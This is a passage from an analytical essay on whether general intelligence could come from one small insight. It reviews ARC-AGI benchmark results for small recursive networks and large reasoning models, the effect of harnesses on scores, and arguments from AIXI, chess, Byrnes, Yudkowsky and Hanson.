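Liao and Gu wanted to know how much of version 1 a system could solve if it saw no data except the puzzle it was solving. Their system, CompressARC, uses the idea behind Solomonoff induction that a short program for the known data is also a good guide to the missing data. They used a small neural network as part of the program and shortened the rest by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters in small steps, instead of searching through all programs.

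For each puzzle, CompressARC starts with random parameters and repeats these steps 2,000 times:

1. It draws random numbers from a distribution that it adjusts as it learns.
2. The network turns these numbers into a probability for every colour in every cell of all the grids, including the missing one.
3. The system estimates how many bits it would take to specify the random numbers and to correct the network's predictions for the known grids.
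4. It changes the parameters and the distribution to reduce this total.

If the network gives a cell's correct colour a probability of 10%, correcting that cell takes 3.3 bits. At 99%, it takes about 0.015 bits. The missing grid adds no bits, so the network can fill it in any way, and it tends to use the regularities it needed for the other grids.

In Color the Boxes, the network had copied the light blue lines after 50 steps. After 350 steps it gave the side boxes the right colours, but its prediction for the middle one was still uncertain. By step 1,500 it almost always produced the correct grid.

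CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters, solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles. A more conventional network that also trained only on the target puzzle solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), CompressARC takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single consumer graphics card, so all 400 evaluation puzzles would take about five and a half days. ARC Prize gives CompressARC's score on version 2 as about 4%.

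These results show that a very small network can learn some new rules from two or three examples without pretraining, but they do not establish that compression alone is responsible. Liao and Gu say they "heavily" engineered the network, and they used the training puzzles to decide what to build into it. The network treats rotated, mirrored and recoloured puzzles alike. It also has an operation that shifts a picture by one cell and separate storage for each combination of features, such as colour and direction.

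The puzzle Color the Boxes shows how much built-in structure can help. Liao and Gu found the rule for the side boxes in the trained network, in a table that linked colours to directions. The design already included a place for such a table, so the network only had to fill it in. In some runs, the network stopped using one of the four pieces of storage it needed, and it then usually failed to recover. Liao and Gu also found that, with the layers they had built in, CompressARC could usually continue a pattern over a short distance but not a long one.

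The whole program is also not especially short. The estimate in step 3 treats the length of the network's parameters as a constant, but at 16 bits each they take up 1.2 million bits. Simply listing the colours of eight grids of the largest size takes only about 24,000 bits. CompressARC therefore searches for a description that is short given a particular network, and its success depends on the network's design, much as Solomonoff's method depends on the reference machine.

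The winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20% on the private test of ARC-AGI-1 by blindly searching through combinations of hand-written operations, so that score is not by itself evidence of a general mechanism.

### Two networks that refine their answers

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents HRM, a brain-inspired model with 27 million parameters and two parts. One part updates quickly and works on details, and the other updates slowly and is supposed to plan. After a round of updates, the model produces an answer, then starts another round from where it left off. During training, it receives a correction after every round.

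For version 1, Wang and colleagues trained HRM on 960 tasks, including the solved examples from the evaluation tasks but not their test answers. They turned each task into up to 1,000 variants by rotating, mirroring, shifting or recolouring the grids. At test time, HRM answered all the variants of a task, and the two most common answers became its two attempts. It solved 40.3% of the public evaluation set.

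ARC Prize then tested HRM on hidden tasks, where it scored 32% on version 1 and 2% on version 2, at a cost of $1.48 and $1.68 per task. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* also describes experiments on why the model works:

- An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about 5 percentage points of HRM, so the brain-inspired structure contributed little.
- Allowing one round of refinement during training raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it.
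- Training only on the 400 evaluation tasks still gave 31%, so most of the performance came from learning those particular tasks.
- With 300 variants per task instead of 1,000, the model did almost as well.

When HRM answers a test question, it receives only the input grid and a label for the task and variant, not the task's examples. It has to learn what each label means during training, so it cannot attempt a task whose label was not in its training. ARC Prize concludes that training stores a separate solution program for each task in the network's parameters, much as CompressARC does for one task at a time.

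*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes a simpler network that did better than HRM. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces HRM's two parts with a single network of two layers and 7 million parameters. TRM keeps the question, its current answer and a set of working notes. It revises the notes six times, then revises the answer, and goes through this cycle three times in each of up to 16 rounds. It trains on the same kind of data as HRM.

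| | CompressARC | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 76,000 | 27 million | 7 million |
| Training data for version 1 | One puzzle | 960 tasks with variants | 960 tasks with variants |
| Version 1, public evaluation | 20% | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| Version 2 | About 4% | 5.0% | 7.8% |

The scores on version 2 are close to nothing. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) warns that results below 5% probably come from chance or accidental pattern matches.

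Jolicoeur-Martineau tested the parts of TRM on very hard Sudoku puzzles, with 1,000 puzzles for training:

| Version of TRM | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Full design | 87.4% |
| Two networks instead of one | 82.4% |
| Four layers with fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
| Answer and notes stored together | 71.9% |
| Training signal reaches only the last updates | 56.5% |

Making the network larger made it worse, probably because it had so little data. Repetition helped a great deal, but Jolicoeur-Martineau writes that no theory yet explains why it beats a larger and deeper network.

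### How small these networks are, and how far they transfer

The parameter counts leave out much of what HRM and TRM store. In TRM, every variant of every task has its own label of 512 learned numbers, which the small network uses to select the rule it applies. With 960 tasks and 1,000 variants of each, the labels come to about 490 million numbers, roughly four times the parameter count of the smallest GPT-2. They cannot be part of the 7 million parameters advertised for TRM.

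The networks also need more computation than their size suggests. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that having few parameters does not reduce a recursive model's computation correspondingly, and that voting over many variants adds more. TRM runs its network 21 times per round, so with 16 rounds and 1,000 variants, a single answer takes about 336,000 runs. Training for ARC-AGI took about three days on four of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip ran at a fifth of its peak speed of roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second, training used about $2 \times 10^{20}$ operations, about as many as nanoGPT needs to reproduce GPT-2.

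These papers give no evidence that the networks can do anything besides solve puzzles. Wang et al. and Jolicoeur-Martineau tested their networks on ARC-AGI, Sudoku and mazes, training a separate one from scratch for each. Liao and Gu suggest that compression could help with drug discovery and protein design, where data are scarce, but did not test this.

No single network design worked best on every type of puzzle. TRM did better at Sudoku without attention, the part of a transformer that relates distant positions to one another, than with it. But without attention it solved none of the mazes and only 29.6% of ARC-AGI version 1. With attention it solved 85.3% of the mazes and 44.6% of version 1, but its Sudoku score fell to 74.7%. The learning method therefore worked well on different types of puzzle only after someone had adapted the network, and what it learned from one type did not transfer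 to another.

The small systems therefore support a limited version of the compactness thesis. A short procedure can learn a narrow rule from very few examples if its designer has chosen suitable assumptions. The small-insight claim requires a procedure that works on many types of problem without a designer choosing assumptions for each.

### How large models caught up on versions 1 and 2

TRM beat some language models many thousands of times its size, including DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters and solved 15.8% of ARC-AGI version 1. But TRM had trained on the solved examples of every task in the test, while R1 is a general-purpose model that has to handle many other kinds of request.

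The breakthrough for large models on version 1 came with reasoning models, which work through a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, and not simply from growth. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, language models that answer immediately still do poorly on it. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 87.5% in its most expensive setting. The average online worker solves 77% of the public evaluation tasks, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), but o3's score is for a different set of tasks.

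But o3's ability did not carry over to version 2. In May 2025 a cheaper setting of o3 scored 53.0% on version 1 and 3.0% on version 2, even though the two versions have the same format and rely on the same Core Knowledge. The winning team in that year's competition reached 24% on version 2 with a 4-billion-parameter model, which it trained on artificially generated puzzles and then trained further during the test. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than 90% on both versions at a negligible cost per task, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

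Reasoning before answering is perhaps the best example in these results of a single idea with broad effects, since it also led to much better coding tools. The idea is easy to state, but *ARC-AGI-3* says that it works only where the underlying model already has enough knowledge of the field and answers can be checked exactly during training. On that account, reasoning made existing knowledge more useful but did not replace it.

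Solving an ARC-AGI task can also take a lot of computation. On one version 1 task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a setting that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

The foundation also suspects that developers, intentionally or not, trained their models on ARC-like puzzles. A developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation's evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think in which numbers stood for colours. The instructions didn't mention ARC-AGI or explain which number meant which colour, but the model used the correct colours in its reasoning, so it had probably seen ARC-AGI data in training.

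This makes the high scores hard to interpret, though it does not prove that they came from such training. If a model has seen enough similar puzzles, its score partly measures skill gained from the developer's training data, which Chollet wanted the test to exclude. The improvement from 3% to over 90% in 14 months would then be weaker evidence of a better way to learn.

### Version 3 and the effect of the harness

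The foundation made the private games of version 3 different from the public ones so that developers couldn't prepare for them in this way. At first, in March 2026, the leading models all scored below 1%, and OpenAI's later GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that models often identified what an action did but failed to infer a general rule from it. Sometimes they misidentified a new game as one from their training, so their learned content hindered them.

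OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task, passes on the model's actions and determines what the model can remember.

ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for models from all companies. It lets a model keep notes of its choice but not the private reasoning that led to them. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own system for managing memory. It preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories into summaries. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the cost of a complete run at each level of reasoning:

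| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
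| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no extra reasoning on the second harness than with maximum reasoning on the standard one. It also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for Sol. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness preserved its reasoning and summarised old material, and it produced a sixth as much text. ARC Prize's harness at the time discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the history when it exceeded 175,000 characters.

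Two settings tripled a score by restoring a form of memory that the models relied on and the standard harness had removed. OpenAI trains its models to work with these settings and uses them in its own products, so they don't seem to be an example of Yudkowsky's last gear, a small addition that makes the whole machine far more powerful. The same kind of memory helped Sol much less than Astra. With it, Sol reached 38.3% on the public games and Astra at least 96.7% on the hidden ones. The sets differ, but the hidden games had been harder for Sol, so the sets probably do not explain Astra's lead. Most of the difference must come from the models themselves, and OpenAI has not published enough about their training for outsiders to say whether a new idea or more data and computation produced it.

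Other additions to a model can raise its score. According to The Decoder, the start-up Poetiq raised GPT-5.2's score on version 2 to 75% with its own prompts and code, without retraining the model. The Decoder gives the human average as 60%. One observer objected that the method was specific to ARC-AGI and might not work elsewhere. For version 3, The Decoder reports, Chollet similarly rejects any harness that was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, but he accepts general settings available to every customer.

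Astra learned faster than people by version 3's measure of experience, the number of actions taken. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human tester on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after AI systems could finish the games. But the comparison leaves out Astra's training, which would count among its priors under Chollet's definition wherever it helped with the games. It also leaves out computing costs. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed.

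ARC Prize regards Astra's result as meaningful progress but doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Their replays give some idea of how the model works. Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record the positions of objects, the rules and its plans. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote new tools for every game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for predicting the guards' patrols. At least in this test, Astra behaved like the "universally adaptable" agent from the discussion of compactness, which makes special-purpose processes as it needs them. The programs it wrote were short, but Astra itself came from a very large training run.

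## From a short definition to a small insight: the inference step by step

Someone who sees AIXI's one-line equation may conclude that one clever idea could produce a broadly capable machine. That conclusion takes five steps:

1. General intelligence has a short definition.
2. Some short program therefore has general intelligence.
3. Such a program can run fast enough to be useful.
4. People could find it through one or a few ideas.
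5. Once they had it, it would quickly become broadly capable, without accumulating content for a long time.

The small-insight claim could be true even without a short definition, because people can build things they cannot define. But the other four statements must all be true for it to hold. Someone who gave each a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give the claim a 24% chance.

### Chess

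Perfect chess, which is short to write but far too slow to run, meets the first two conditions and fails the third. Let $v(s)$ be the best result that the player to move can force from position $s$, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Then

$$v(s) = \begin{cases} \text{the result} & \text{if the game is over} \\ \max_m \bigl(-v(s_m)\bigr) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s_m$ is the position after move $m$. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. Apart from the rules of chess, a program that follows this definition needs only a few lines.

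Suppose a typical position has 30 legal moves and a game lasts 80 moves, counting both sides. The program then has to examine about $30^{80}$, or $10^{118}$, continuations. At $10^{18}$ per second this would take $10^{100}$ seconds, and the universe is only about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old.

A single idea, alpha-beta pruning, greatly reduces the work. The program stops examining a move as soon as one reply shows that it is worse than a move already found. In the best case this halves the exponent, to about $10^{59}$ continuations, which is still far too many. Pruning does make short searches practical. Looking eight moves ahead means examining about 1.6 million positions in the best case, instead of 650 billion. But a program that stops after eight moves has to estimate who is ahead, and the definition of perfect play doesn't include a method for doing that.

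Developers have found two ways to get good estimates. Deep Blue's engineers programmed it to look for thousands of features in a position, many chosen and tuned by hand. DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, started with only the rules and trained a neural network on about 44 million games against itself. Within hours it was stronger than a leading conventional program, although the training used thousands of specialised chips. The same method also mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi, with a separately trained network for each game.

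So a short definition does not guarantee a useful program, even when a short program exists. The definition of perfect play also didn't include a way to prune the search or judge an unfinished game. But AlphaZero replaced most of the handmade parts of chess programs with one learning procedure, so chess does not show that strong play requires thousands of them.

AlphaZero started from a few ideas and then learned very fast, which is close to what the small-insight claim predicts, at least for board games. Board games make this unusually easy, though, because every game has a clear result and the rules provide a perfect simulator, which nobody has for a task like running a hospital. With that simulator, a program can play millions of games without waiting for anything in the outside world.

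### How far the two definitions reach

Legg and Hutter's definition and Chollet's support different parts of the inference.

| Step | Legg and Hutter | Chollet |
|---|---|---|
| Short definition | Yes, once somebody has chosen a reference machine | Yes, once somebody has chosen the tasks and their values |
| Short program | None for AIXI; AIXItl has one | The formula does not limit or reward shortness |
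| Fast enough | The score ignores computing cost, and AIXItl is far too slow | The score ignores computing cost |
| One or a few ideas | No evidence | No evidence |
| No long accumulation of content | Slow learning lowers the score only where it costs reward | Needing more experience lowers the score, but so does built-in knowledge |

Neither definition describes how people would discover the program. Even AIXI's short formula leaves the choice of prior open, and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI useless.

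Bakshi (2026) starts from these definitions and reaches the opposite conclusion. *What General Intelligence Requires* combines the two into a working definition, then lists 23 constraints on general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. Bakshi argues that the constraints belong to different levels of description, and that the concepts of one level cannot be translated into those of another. He therefore infers that no single architectural advance can produce artificial general intelligence (AGI).

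The inference is weak. Even if nobody can express legal obligation in the vocabulary of computing, one mechanism might still learn both to meet obligations and to write programs, as human brains do.

### Definitions that presuppose an answer

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, argue that many disputes about AI come from unstated assumptions about what intelligence is. Realists, in their terms, think intelligence is a single universal capacity, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of agent and environment, with no common scale.

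Pluralists cite, for example, the desert ant, which finds its way home by keeping track of the distances and directions it travels. This works well in a featureless desert but would work badly in a forest, where obstacles force detours and landmarks are a better guide. Pluralists conclude that there is no best way to navigate. Realists answer that both methods are approximate solutions to one problem, planning a path under uncertainty. Pluralists reply that this problem exists only in the observer's description.

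Oldenburg and colleagues count Legg and Hutter's score as realist because adding up an agent's results in different environments assumes that the results are comparable. The sum gives every agent a number even if the results aren't comparable, so the score can't be used to test that assumption. The score allows different methods to be best in different environments, so the ant is not a counterexample to it. But the ranking of two navigators depends on the weights given to deserts and forests, which depend on the reference machine.

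A common scale also doesn't imply a common mechanism. A decathlete's single score combines ten events that require quite different abilities. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that believing intelligence is a real capacity is separate from believing it is a single one, but say that AI researchers usually believe both. Legg and Hutter's formula requires only a common scale. Someone can accept the formula and still expect the highest-scoring practical system to consist of thousands of parts.

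They also count Chollet's puzzle benchmark as realist because it combines many tasks into one score. Chollet himself seems to fit better in their intermediate category, for people who mix the two views, since in 2019 he rejected an absolute scale and insisted on choosing a scope first.

Pluralism also rules out a compact core in advance. If every strategy that helps a species survive counts as intelligence, there is no general capacity for such a core to explain. Oldenburg and colleagues admit that the word "intelligence" would then no longer distinguish anything.

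A definition can also have several parts by construction. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that an AGI is an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, describes how they measure this. They use ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
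- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

The final score is the plain average. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, got 58%.

A system can score at most 10% from any one ability, so this definition always makes general intelligence look like a collection of abilities. But the list describes what a system can do, and a single learning procedure might have produced all ten abilities.

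Fourati objects to the plain average because it lets a system make up for completely lacking one ability by doing well in the others. He prefers averages that penalise imbalance. For two abilities with scores of 100 and 20, the plain average is 60, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 45. Fourati's measure covers a range of such averages and gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%.

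The choice of average can make the same improvement look like a small gain or a breakthrough. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30% there and is otherwise identical. Its plain average would rise only from 58% to 61%. Under his version of the geometric mean, its score would jump from 16% to about 55%, which would make memory look like Yudkowsky's last gear.

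Even GPT-5's 16% is partly an artefact of how Fourati handles zeros. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number. If that number were a thousand times larger, the 16% would roughly double.

Test results seem at first to support the idea of a single capacity. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in their scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did the same analysis for 19 language models on five benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for 90% of the variation.

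However, a statistical factor need not be a mechanism. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, and later models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the improvement over time, the figure fell to 77%. On four of the benchmarks, the factor accounted for 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but for 64% among four released from September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Four models are too few to establish a trend. If the decline is real, models are becoming more specialised even as their average scores rise.

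### The brain as an existence proof

Since the definitions ignore running time, people who expect a small, fast mechanism usually point to the human brain. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, gives one of the clearest recent defenses of this view in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025). He argues that an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" exists and would lead to a far more powerful kind of AI than today's language models.

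In his view, the whole cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts in a random state. The algorithm has to be simple enough to fit in the human genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet with this one brain design, unmodified, people invented farming, science and rockets, which have little to do with the conditions it evolved in.

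This is a better argument than one from AIXI's short formula, because brains exist and run on limited resources. It is less clear that an algorithm encoded in the genome must be simple. The genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, so it holds up to 6 billion bits, about three times the size of the smallest GPT-2's parameters. Only part of the genome can describe the brain's learning algorithm, but nobody knows how large that part is.

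A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that important parts of the algorithm may also lie outside the genes, in the other machinery that builds the brain. This is a biological version of the reference-machine problem. A cell interprets the genome much as a universal machine interprets a program, so a short genome may depend on a complicated cell.

Byrnes guesses that human-level AI running at human speed would need only about one consumer gaming graphics card, even for training from scratch. He bases this largely on his views about what the brain computes, so it is only as reliable as those views.

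Another commenter puts the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. This is less than a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4's training run. But a top gaming card, running at its peak rate of roughly $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, would take 32 years. To learn as much within weeks, a machine would need hundreds of cards or a more efficient algorithm than the one behind this estimate.

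### One idea or thousands

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) states that intelligence is "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". People often treat Yudkowsky as the main defender of a simple core, which is nearly the opposite of this early view. The paper compares the mind to a body whose organs depend on one another. Removing the heart stops the whole system rather than making the person slightly less efficient.

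He blamed much of AI's past failure on "physics envy", the hope that one discovery would explain intelligence as a few equations explain motion. Researchers had claimed the secret was logic, or parallel processing, or randomness, and each time had left out most of what minds do. He thought this hope also led them to discard useful work. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, which could modify its own rules of thumb, had produced impressive results, but hardly anyone reused its design, apparently because they saw it as a failed theory of intelligence rather than a useful tool.

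Yudkowsky still expected capability to grow in an unusual way. Evolution produced very complex animals first and general intelligence last, because every part had to be useful as soon as it appeared. Engineers can plan ahead and add several parts at once, so they might start with a general intelligence that has all the necessary subsystems in crude form. Once it had any intelligence at all, it could help build the rest.

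This is probably his strongest case for a sudden rise. It requires a system complete enough to improve itself, which might take many ideas to build, so it doesn't require a compact core. By his 2008 debate with Hanson, he had moved somewhat towards the idea of a decisive insight, but not to a single principle.

The essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* defends a single principle. It says that Yudkowsky shares its general outlook, but that it does not represent his views. One of its analogies is Turing-completeness, the ability to run any program. A system is either Turing-complete or not, and very simple systems can be. The essay argues that human intelligence is similarly universal, because people can form a concept of any system they meet, from subatomic particles to markets, and can use pen and paper when their memory runs out. On this argument, any agent that has to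 cope with a world larger than its own mind would need the same universal intelligence.

But Turing-completeness has the same weakness as exhaustive chess search, because a Turing machine with the right program can do whatever a modern computer does but may take far longer. The essay treats limits on memory and speed as only quantitative, but the small-insight claim is about practical capability, which can depend entirely on those limits. Even if it is easy to make a system universal in principle, making it fast at many useful things may still require a great deal of machinery.

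Hanson argued from the history of technology. In 1962, the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood the computer, the most powerful invention of his century, earlier than almost anyone, and he aimed for the kind of self-improvement that should produce rapid gains. Yet his team never became radically more productive. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

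Hanson thought the team failed because it lacked the thousands of small insights that usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users, not because it lacked a few key ones. He doubted that even a trip into the future to see modern software would have made much difference.

Yudkowsky replied that the important factor is how quickly a project's output becomes an input to further improvement. Engelbart's tools helped people work but didn't change the people themselves. An AI that improved its own thinking could find many of the small insights by itself. The Engelbart case is therefore good evidence about inventions that people have to learn to use, but weaker evidence about machines that learn. It does show that a correct and important idea can take decades to produce its benefits.

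One objection is that if a single idea could do so much, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies where people could make a large profit, but he lists a few things people could have invented years earlier, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Most of these are weak parallels. Wheels on suitcases were an overlooked convenience, not something thousands of well-funded researchers were looking for. Also, an unfinished version of a powerful learning method would probably be useful, so other researchers could notice and copy it before anyone completed it.

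Commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* disagree about what recent progress implies. One points out that several alternatives to the transformer have matched it without clearly surpassing it, which suggests that most gains come from scale rather than clever design. Another replies that these alternatives may all share a limitation of the general approach. Both readings fit the evidence. Similar performance among similar designs is weak evidence about how a very different, untried design would perform.

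### A learner without its content

A short, fast learning program, if somebody finds one, could still take a long time to become broadly capable. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* contrasts two hypotheses. On the compact hypothesis, improving one procedure helps nearly everywhere. On the ensemble hypothesis, a general system chooses or creates many narrow problem-solvers, and getting better in one field does little for the others. A system that has to deal with 1,000 fields may then need 1,000 separate improvements, so the essay predicts a much slower rise in capability under this hypothesis.

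The essay leans towards that hypothesis because of how people recognise faces. Damage to one brain region can leave an adult unable to recognise faces but still able to tell objects apart, and in very rare cases brain damage impairs object recognition but spares faces. At six months, babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. The essay argues that a fully general mechanism for recognising faces would not narrow in this way.

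The narrowing has another explanation, however, since a general learner that sees mostly human faces would also become specialised in them. The essay itself notes that in people born blind, the visual cortex takes over other tasks such as reading braille. What an area does therefore depends at least partly on its input. Yudkowsky also mentions a finding that the machinery for recognising faces may serve other kinds of fine visual expertise. A single learning procedure could therefore have produced the specialised regions found in adults. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces this view to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who found that the cortex has much the same simple structure throughout.

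Even if the cortex is a uniform learner, it may depend on a complicated set of goals. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and suggests that evolution gave the brain many specific signals to train different parts of the cortex. *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* summarises Byrnes's similar view that the brain combines large-scale learning algorithms with specific evolved reflexes. If he is right, somebody could discover the learning algorithm and still not know how to direct it towards useful skills. AlphaZero did not have this problem because winning was the only signal it needed.

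Hanson's case is strongest on the content itself. Even a baby, which inherits a great deal and has adults to teach it, takes about two decades to become a skilled adult. The small networks that did well on ARC-AGI also needed either suitable assumptions built in by a designer or a large set of puzzles to train on. Nearly everything a scientist knows comes from other people, who took centuries to work it out.

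Byrnes replies that people who think mainly about language models imagine this process wrongly. If an AI has to run a restaurant, they think of collecting emails and files from successful restaurants or building a simulated one for training. No human restaurant owner has ever prepared that way. The world's 8 billion people all have basically the same brain design, and when they want to do something new, they work out how. A brain-like AI could do the same, and would read much faster. Byrnes imagines one that studies a new subject, such as cryptocurrency, for a day, which would be like months or years for the AI, and then understands it better than any human expert.

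An AI could acquire existing knowledge quickly by reading, so it would probably need less time than humans have historically taken. But restaurant owners learn much of what they know by trying things with customers, and thinking faster would not make customers arrive sooner. The AI could run many restaurants at once if people allowed it to. It would probably learn fields it can study through text or simulation before those that depend on slow experiments.

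*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* also allows for such a delay. After human brains reached their modern size, people lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years before building civilisations. Similarly, an AI might contain the core of general intelligence for some time before becoming very capable. But the essay warns that the delay could be very short in a large modern training run, because the core would start with far more computing power than it needed and might pass human ability within a few steps of training.

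The ensemble hypothesis does not guarantee a slow rise either, since broad capability could arrive quickly without a compact core. One commenter on the compactness essay asks why an AI couldn't simply learn every field. If one copy of the system could learn any of 1,000 fields in a month, 1,000 copies could learn them all in that month, assuming they have enough data and computers and can share what they learn.

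### The reverse inference

AIXI can't be computed, but that doesn't rule out a compact, practical form of general intelligence, because a task may be impossible to solve perfectly in every case and still be easy to solve well in the cases that come up. Sceptics sometimes make the opposite mistake and conclude that no such form can exist.

Linear programming, which means finding the best plan under a set of limits, is a good example. A typical problem is to find the cheapest delivery schedule for a given number of trucks. In 1947 George Dantzig invented the simplex method, a short procedure that moves from one candidate plan to a better neighbouring one until no neighbour is better. Victor Klee and George Minty showed in 1972 that a version of the method can take about $2^n$ steps on specially constructed problems with $n$ variables, or about $10^{15}$ steps for 50 variables. Yet on real business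 problems the method usually needs only a few times as many steps as there are limits, and companies have used it for decades.

The bounds on general learners, including Legg's theorem, also concern worst cases. A practical system can ignore most of these cases, just as people can be intelligent without being able to factor the product of two 300-digit primes. AlphaZero never came close to solving chess, but it still played far better than any human.

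The simplex method works in only one field, and many hard problems have no comparable shortcut, so its success does not show that intelligence is like linear programming. Whether a single short method could be good enough across most fields depends on the kinds of regularity in the world.

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* suggests that the more structure a set of problems has, the more likely it is that one procedure can handle them all. A commenter disagrees and describes two imaginary landscapes in which a system looks for the highest point. One has a single broad hill covered in random bumps. It is hard to exploit fully, but the best available strategy is a simple rule that models the hill. The other is a flat plain with a hundred tall, narrow spikes. A system can gain far more there, but it has to find and learn each spike separately.

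The commenter thinks the actual world has simple underlying principles, but historical accidents have made its parts very different. The best approach might then be a general way of learning many specialised methods. Such a learner could be compact, but it would still have to learn about each part of the world.
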